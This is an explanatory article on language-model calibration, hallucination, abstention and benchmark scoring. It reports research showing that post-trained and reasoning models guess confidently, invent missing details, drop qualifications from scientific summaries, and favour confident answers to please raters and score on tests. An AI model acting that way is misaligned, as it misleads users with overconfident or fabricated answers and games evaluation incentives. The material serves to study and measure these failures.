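Suppose a model starts its answer with "Paris" 40% of the time and with "It" 60% of the time, and half of the answers starting with "It" go on to name Paris. The total probability of naming Paris is 0.7. Lowering it to 0.6 means lowering the probability of "Paris" as the first token from 0.40 to 0.34, and the probability of naming Paris after "It" from 0.50 to 0.39. To compute these changes, the network must predict how likely it is to name Paris before it generates the first token. It can make this prediction without information about which answer is correct.

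Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if the values of $g$ were available, but they do not prove that training would find it. The full argument is therefore a conjecture with one step proved and two partly supported, but experiments can test its predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may fail after post-training that does not use cross-entropy loss. It may also fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model cannot predict its final answer before working it out.

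### Testing calibration by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics, mostly competition-level mathematics, trivia, and facts chosen to be hard for earlier models. Each prompt contained five worked examples showing whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the measure of the model's confidence.

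| Model | Style of answer | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word, phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Well calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base | Step-by-step reasoning | May fail | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | May fail | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step-by-step reasoning | May fail | Underconfident on school mathematics, overconfident on the harder set |

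Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, though much less accurate. Models were underconfident when reasoning step by step because of how the test defines confidence. If 60% of a model's solutions reach the right answer and the rest reach various wrong ones, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 0.6. When this happens on most questions, accuracy is near 100% and confidence is far below it.

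A comparison of three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters suggests that preference training is the stage of post-training that worsens calibration. The base model and a version further trained on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, which was also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was much less well calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but the result fits the theory, since preference training does not use a proper scoring rule.

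The researchers also tested the self-prediction condition directly. They gave five Qwen base models a small set of extra weights and trained each to output, straight from the question, the distribution of final answers that the original model would produce. Where this was hard to learn, the original model was usually poorly calibrated. The hard cases were step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model answering in sentences. This check needs no reference answers, so it could help detect miscalibration on ungraded questions.

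The same theory may explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training as long as the error rate falls, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the test loss rose while accuracy improved.

The problem of the 70% who assert A remains, because these results depend on test questions that resemble the training text, in which widely repeated answers to trivia questions are mostly right. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their theory not to apply to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that matches what people write will be overconfident on questions selected because most people get them wrong.

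### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A calibrated model can still make errors, even on ordinary questions. When it answers with a confidence of 0.6, it is wrong 40% of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove lower limits on a base model's error rate, even when its training text contains no errors.

Their first theorem compares generating text with judging it. Take a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. In the judging task, half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge by accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$. Writing $\text{err}$ for the share of generated texts that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ for the share of test items misjudged, the theorem is

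$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the miscalibration at that one threshold, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives the accepted texts and the total the training distribution gives them. This gap should be small in a base model, by the rescaling argument about loss.

The factor of 2 follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts an error, that error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. If the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts as a whole the same total probability as the training distribution does, so the missing probability must go to other rejected texts. The valid texts among them can receive at most $|V|/|E|$ in total,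 because each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest goes to errors.

A model's error rate can be very close to the theorem's lower limit, as the example of a single unknown birthday shows. There are 365 possible replies, of which one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is right about every error and wrong about every valid item, so its error rate is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364}$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

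The theorem turns a question about generation into one about classification, where the causes of error are better understood. Correct spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, so judging it is easy and base models rarely misspell words. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so judging them is hard. Errors also occur when a pattern exists but the model cannot represent it well. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, older models that predict each word from the previous two. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "out of" when the pronoun came earlier, so it must be wrong at least half the time on a balanced pair of such sentences. Similarly, current models sometimes miscount letters because they process tokens instead of letters.

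### One-off facts and the missing mass

A model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern depends on how many of them are missing from its training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often the missing facts will come up, even though nobody can list them. I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once. If one mention is hidden at random, there is a 20% chance that the same person's birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The hidden mention stands in for the next new one, so about 20% of new mentions should concern people whose birthdays are absent from the data. This share is the missing mass, the total probability of everything not yet seen.

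If a calibrated base model answers questions about those people as readily as the training text does, it can only guess, and it is wrong 364 times in 365. Its error rate over all birthday questions is then about $0.2 \times 364/365$, or 19.9%. The general theorem, proved in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, covers any method of training on $N$ examples. If $s$ is the share of examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and every question has at least $|E|$ wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

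$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With 20% one-off birthdays and perfect calibration, the lower limit on the error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples. For a million examples it is only 7.7%, because the third term is still large, and for the 1,000 mentions above it is below zero, so it gives no information. The supplement also describes a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most 20.0% with a billion examples, so the lower limit at that scale cannot be much higher than 18.9%.

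That method memorises every birthday in the data, including those that appear only once. It makes errors only about people whose birthdays are missing, and the birthdays that appear once matter only because they indicate how many such people there are. A real network may also lose or mix up facts that appear once, which would add to the errors.

The theorem assumes that training examples contain no falsehoods, that each question has one correct answer, which is random, unrelated to the others and can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect false training data and multiple wordings to make hallucination more common. If the facts do follow a pattern, a model could do better than the limit by learning it. The limit also doesn't cover facts that appear many times. It is close to zero for country capitals,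 which models rarely get wrong, but it is also low for book and article references, which models have often invented. Kalai and colleagues suspect that models invent references because the network stores titles less well than a database would.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between one-off facts and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which choose each word from the previous one alone, on lists of film facts. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed below the share of one-off facts because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts from that share, also rose.

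They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. When 28% of the facts appeared only once, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times late in training to make the model overconfident about them. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, because the model generated the repeated facts more often and uncertain ones less often. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas with ordinary training it would have kept improving. The best timing differed between networks. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition cut it by only 8% to 10%. The experiment supports the theorem's trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but a model that avoids errors by repeating a few facts would not be much use to someone asking about the others.

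### Abstention and the charge of inevitability

In OpenAI's summary of the newer work, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, although the title of an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated language models must hallucinate*, could suggest otherwise. The newer work's theorem allows for abstention through $\delta$. A model that memorises every birthday in its data and says "I don't know" about everyone else makes no errors, but it abstains much more often than the training text does. With a missing mass of 20%, $\delta$ is also about 20%, so the lower limit falls to zero.

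Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. A calibrated base model learns to abstain as often as its training examples do, but if those examples contain answers about people it has no data on, it will answer questions about such people too. The model has to abstain on the questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the writers of the training text did not know which questions those would be.

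Kalai and colleagues conclude that an assistant which does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities should no longer match the frequencies of text. Its confidence in the answers it does give could still be calibrated in the usual sense. An assistant needs some such measure of confidence to abstain well, and estimating confidence can be easier than finding the answer. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. They argue that hallucination persists after post-training partly because tests give no credit for "I don't know".

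### From a distribution to a sentence

When a language model answers a question, the software must choose one of the possible continuations. Suppose a calibrated model gives the opening year of a bridge as 1931 with probability 0.40, 1932 with 0.35 and 1933 with 0.25. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, outputs 1931 every time and is right on 40% of such questions. Sampling draws a year at random according to the probabilities, so its chance of being right is $0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.345$, or 34.5%. Either way, the reader sees a sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1931", which doesn't show that the model considered 1932 almost as likely.

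Asking the question repeatedly recovers some of the lost distribution if the answers are sampled, but none under greedy decoding. Sampled answers can still mislead, because the software often divides the scores by a temperature before sampling, as in temperature scaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the three years would come up 46%, 36% and 18% of the time, so the answers would agree more often than they would under the model's own probabilities.

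The most likely text may not express the most likely answer. When asked which city hosted the 1924 Summer Olympics, a model might give "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.40, "Paris" 0.30 and "It was Paris" 0.30. Greedy decoding outputs "Amsterdam", although the two Paris answers total 0.60. Sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning would show that Paris is more likely.

A reply can express doubt in words, as in "probably 1931". But the model generates the token or tokens for "probably" by the same process as those for the year, and no step in decoding checks that "probably" appears when the probability of the year is low.

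### Qualifications lost in summaries

A model summarising a text can also leave out limits that the text places on its conclusions. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: dropping the reference to a particular group of patients or a quantity, changing a past-tense result to the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One trial had found that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and did not mention the dose or duration.

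Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts contained one when the model was simply asked for a summary, and when it was also told not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Source of summary | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

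Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way except Claude, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals overall. For 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's readers. Decoding may be part of the cause, since the odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also suspect post-training, in which people may prefer confident answers to careful ones.

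The study measures how widely a claim applies, which is related to certainty but not the same. Many of the broadened summaries still contained words such as "may" or "suggests". The study also counts every change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, which is strict, since some readers would see only a difference in style. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Doubt can also disappear before a model starts to summarise. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one model and found that, in some fields, the model read a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section.

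Newer models can err the other way, by adding doubt. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six recent systems whether research questions had already been studied. Forty of the questions came from newly accepted papers that the systems' searches could not find. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of these questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers based on the same search results, it plainly called only 8% unstudied, and mostly described related work as having already answered much of the question. For the other five systems, the gap between the two kinds of answer was at least 30 percentage points. When a question had been studied and the relevant paper was available, all six said so plainly in at least 88% of answers.

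The hedging was largely due to similar papers. In a separate set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%, though the systems classified nearly all the questions as open in both cases. Zyskind also tried building the answer from a fixed template that gave the yes-or-no judgement first and then used the model's own checks of the cited papers. This raised Astra's share of plain statements from 8% to 95% without any new search.

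## How post-training and test scoring affect what a model will assert

A base model learns to match the frequencies of text, which keeps its probabilities roughly calibrated on ordinary questions. Most post-training instead trains the model to get a high score from a person or a program. The model can often raise that score by moving probability towards one answer, or by leaving out the word "probably".

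### How preference training concentrates probability

In preference training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply $a$ a score $r_a$, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers one reply to the other:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

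Suppose two replies name the same year, but one adds "probably", and people choose the plain one 55% of the time. The plain reply's score is then higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2.

Next, developers train the assistant to produce replies with high scores, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from the model it started as. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of a reply would be

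$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{r_a/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a score difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the plain reply by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If 30% of the original replies contained "probably", about 5% would contain it after training, even though people preferred the plain version by only 55 to 45.

The same arithmetic can concentrate probability on one answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 on a group of similar questions, and people prefer A to B 55% of the time. Training then raises the probability of A to 0.92, but A is still right on only 60% of the questions. This change would worsen the cross-entropy loss but improve the average reward-model score.

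Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that the human ratings used in such training are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, describe two related findings from 2025. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues blamed "preference collapse", in which a model trained to give preferred answers neglects alternatives that may be right.

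### Separating the chat format from the training

Comparisons of base and post-trained models, such as OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, usually changed the prompt format as well as the training. Researchers gave the base model plain text to continue and the post-trained model a chat template, which marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Assistants tend to open with words such as "Sure", so the format alone might have distorted the probabilities of their first tokens.

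Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by also giving post-trained models the plain text. They tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They computed the ECE and the Brier score from the probabilities of all the options, not only the chosen one. The table gives averages over the six models.

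| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained model, chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Training added 0.131 to the ECE, and the chat template added another 0.027. The Brier score got worse even though accuracy rose. The total increase in ECE varied widely between models. With both training and the template, the ECE of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while that of the smallest Gemma model rose from 0.062 to 0.421. The experiment didn't test the stages of post-training separately, so it can't show which one made calibration worse. In the Mistral comparison described earlier, calibration got much worse at the preference stage.

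The chat template also affects how a model rates its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Models wrote percentages that were 18 points higher on average when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Calibration was better when it was in the user's turn, which suggests moving the answer there as a simple correction. But the researchers asked about all four options for every question, so only a quarter of the answers were right, and almost anything that lowers confidence overall will improve calibration in that setting.

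### What rewarding only the final answer does

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them largely on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I can't tell".

Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. It makes ten attempts at a problem, of which two are right, five are wrong and three are abstentions, so the average reward is 0.2. A common training method makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, so it discourages each abstention as much as each wrong answer. If no attempt is right, every reward equals the average of 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem, even if abstaining was the best reply. The training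 problems also nearly always have answers, so the model gets little practice at recognising those that don't.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to unanswerable questions, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. The researchers created unanswerable mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

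The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Abstention included asking for details or giving a clear caveat, as well as saying "I don't know". A small language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

Two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the fields that reasoning training concentrates on. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often invented it. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones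 but fail to abstain.

Both of those models learned to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning, so they give only indirect evidence about the reward's effect. Tülu 3 allows a more direct test because it is a series of open models with a saved version from each stage of post-training. Training on example answers and then on preferences mostly increased abstention. The next stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this clear-cut reward has too much influence on how models handle unclear questions.

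The Tülu results also complicate the case against preference training, because it can increase abstention even when it worsens calibration. A model can learn from examples that certain kinds of question, such as those about the distant future, call for "I don't know" without learning how often its other answers are right. But abstention on questions with missing details dropped sharply when the model trained on example answers, possibly because few of the examples had details missing.

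Larger models did not abstain more reliably. Average recall was nearly the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. A written instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many needless refusals. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so recall may differ in current models.

### More reasoning, with and without an answer to find

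Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, cutting it off at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens and making it answer. With more reasoning, the model was more accurate on answerable problems. It abstained on unanswerable problems about as often in one set of school mathematics problems and less often in another. The R1-trained Llama showed the same pattern, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they changed its reasoning-effort setting.

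Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that extra reasoning can also make a model overconfident about questions that do have answers. On their account, the first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis. Later tokens are mostly consistent with it, and this consistency raises the model's stated confidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama model 47 trick questions, such as counting puzzles and misleading syllogisms. They varied the instructions across four levels of reasoning, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work, and used a follow-up prompt to ask for a confidence between 0 and 1.

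Hiremath and Hiremath's results support the opposite conclusion at least as well. Accuracy rose from 46% without reasoning to 74% with the most reasoning, while average confidence rose only from about 0.95 to 0.98, so the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.25. They base their argument instead on the ECE, which they report as 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a little and 0.015 with the most. Those figures cannot be right, because the ECE averages the absolute gaps in the bins and so cannot be smaller than the overall gap. That gap was at least 0.245 at every level of reasoning.

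The experiment is weak evidence for either side. Only 42% of the replies contained both a usable answer and a usable number, and uncertain replies were probably more likely to lack one or the other. Accuracy also fell from 73% with brief reasoning to 65% with a medium amount, so more reasoning did not always improve it.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. On a trick question, longer reasoning can lead to the right answer, and higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the model stays nearly certain. When a question is missing information, there is no right answer, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to invent the missing details. The results also depend on how confidence is measured. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement among sampled answers instead of a stated number, and by that measure models that reasoned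 step by step were underconfident on school mathematics.

### Why guessing never loses

Developers choose between models and training methods largely by their scores on public tests. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because whatever a test-taker believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being marked right.

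Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, so a helpful-looking guess may still score higher than an honest abstention. They worry that a separate test for hallucination changes little as long as the main tests reward guessing.

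Researchers compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions first as written, then with a added note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
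| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the original questions, o4-mini was more accurate than the other model but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappeared once both models guessed, so an accuracy ranking would have favoured o4-mini for guessing more often rather than for having more knowledge.

### Error penalties and the threshold for answering

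The classic remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when $p > (1-p)L$. Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $p(1+L) > L$, and therefore

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold $t$ is 0 without a penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. The user in an earlier example who lost 4 points by acting on a wrong answer had a threshold of 80% for the same reason. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving $t$ points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A student who gets 75% credit for a blank should answer only when more than 75% sure. This scoring rewards the right decision about whether to answer at one threshold, whereas training with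 a proper scoring rule rewards an accurate probability at every level.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether such scoring would change which methods developers adopt. In February 2026 they ran four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one; otherwise it abstained. The score in the table subtracts 1 point for each error, so the share of wrong answers equals the share of right answers minus the score.

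| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Score, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a drop from 0.49 to 0.42 and might reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, however, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.28. The safeguard improves GPT-5's score at any penalty above about 0.23 (7 divided by 30). It can't catch an error that the model makes twice, so 14 wrong answers per 100 remain.

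### Stating the scoring rule in the prompt

If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, the prompt doesn't indicate how cautious the model should be. The right level of caution depends on the stakes. A question about a lift's weight limit calls for more caution than one about an acronym's meaning, because an invented limit could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which state the scoring rule alongside each question. For a penalty of 1, the prompt would state that right answers earn 1 point and wrong ones lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the prompt would tell the model to make its best guess.

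When the prompt stated the scoring, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 without the safeguard, and reached 0.30 with it. The safeguard now helped all four models at every penalty tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, where abstaining made no sense, the model instead chose the better of its two answers, which raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 0.50 to 0.51. That result shows that a second answer helps slightly with guessing, but it doesn't show that abstaining has no downside.

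Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the safeguard all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question. A model given a threshold of 90% still needs a good estimate of its own chance of being right, and these models overestimated theirs.

The main objection to open rubrics is that real users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right answer would do good. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing everywhere else. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model judges the stakes correctly from context, if people can agree on how bad each kind of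 error is. More narrowly, stated rules show whether a model can adjust its caution at all, and they stop a cautious model from scoring below a reckless one merely because nobody told it to guess.

Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstaining is also crude. An answer such as "I would guess 1931, but check it" may help a reader more than a bare date or a refusal, but none of these scoring rules gives it separate credit.

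### What AA-Omniscience measures

Some public rankings now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score counts 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. The penalty for an error is again 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

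Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, only slightly above 0. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy but a lower net score because it guessed more often.

The current version dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first in both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. There is no sign that training on the public questions, a tenth of the original set, inflated the results. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones.

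The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis defines it as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator contains only the questions that the model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 of every 100 questions right. Its net score, the number right minus the number wrong, is 67, so it gets $79 - 67 = 12$ wrong. Of the 21 questions it did not get right, it therefore answered 12 wrongly, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%. A user who counted only clearly right and wrong answers would find 12 wrong out of 91, or 13%.

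A model that refuses every question gives no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is $0/100 = 0$, but its accuracy and net score are also 0. Very small models can come close to this. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis table, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. The two Gemini models are a different case, but their low rate also comes with fewer right answers. Neither has one of the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so their accuracy can be at most about 66%.

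The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9 questions per 100 that it got neither right nor wrong, it would have 88 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, and its rate would rise from 57% to 100%.

The measure now counts towards a headline ranking. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of version 5.0 of the company's overall Intelligence Index, and the share of non-hallucinations contributes 5%. A wrong guess can therefore now lower a model's score. But if both percentages enter the index unchanged, a model in Claude Fable 5.2's position would also score lower if it replaced one abstention per 100 questions with a right answer. It would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 because its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

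The net score avoids that problem because every extra right answer raises it, but it fixes the penalty for an error at 1. With a penalty of 9, Claude Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers would score $79 - 108 = -29$, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refusing every question. A model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 4% would give 1.6 wrong answers per 100 questions. At a penalty of 1, it would score 58 and lose to Claude Fable 5.2, which would score 67. At a penalty of 9, it would score 46 and win, unless Claude Fable 5.2 abstained more often when told of the higher penalty.

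## Estimating what a model does not know with ensembles and Bayesian methods

To abstain sensibly, a model needs a measure of its uncertainty due to limited data. A single probability cannot provide one, since a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads. Researchers therefore compare several models that fit the same data equally well. These models agree where the data determine the answer but can differ widely elsewhere.

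The line $y = x$ passes through the three data points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and so does the curve $y = x + 0.1x(x-1)(x-2)$. At $x = 1.5$, between the points, the two predictions are 1.50 and 1.46. At $x = 5$, far from any data, they are 5 and 11.

### Averaging over plausible models

The Bayesian method averages the predictions of every possible model, weighted by plausibility. Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, which in a neural network are its weights, and $D$ for the training data. A prior, $p(\theta)$, states how plausible each setting of the parameters is before training. Multiplying it by the probability that the setting gives to the data, and rescaling the total to 1, produces the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D)$. The prediction for a new input $x$ is then

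$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

For the coin of unknown bias, $\theta$ is the bias. The integral gives the rule quoted earlier from Dawid, $(r+1)/(n+2)$, which equals 75% after eight heads in ten tosses.

For a model with one parameter, a computer can approximate the integral by trying a hundred values. But for a network with a million weights, trying every combination of ten values per weight would take $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations, and no formula gives the integral directly. Researchers instead generate a small number $M$ of plausible models and average their predictions. There are three common ways to generate these models.

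*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) describes deep ensembles, which consist of several networks trained separately with a proper scoring rule. Each network starts from different random weights, so it usually ends at a different solution. In Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, a deep ensemble that averaged the predictions of ten networks beat temperature scaling on distorted images.

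Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and developers normally stop using it once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same input $M$ times with different units switched off, and average the results.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the final weights. The flatter the loss, the wider the range of weights that would fit the data. The method therefore puts a bell curve over the weights, with a variance equal to the inverse of the curvature, and draws $M$ sets of weights from it.

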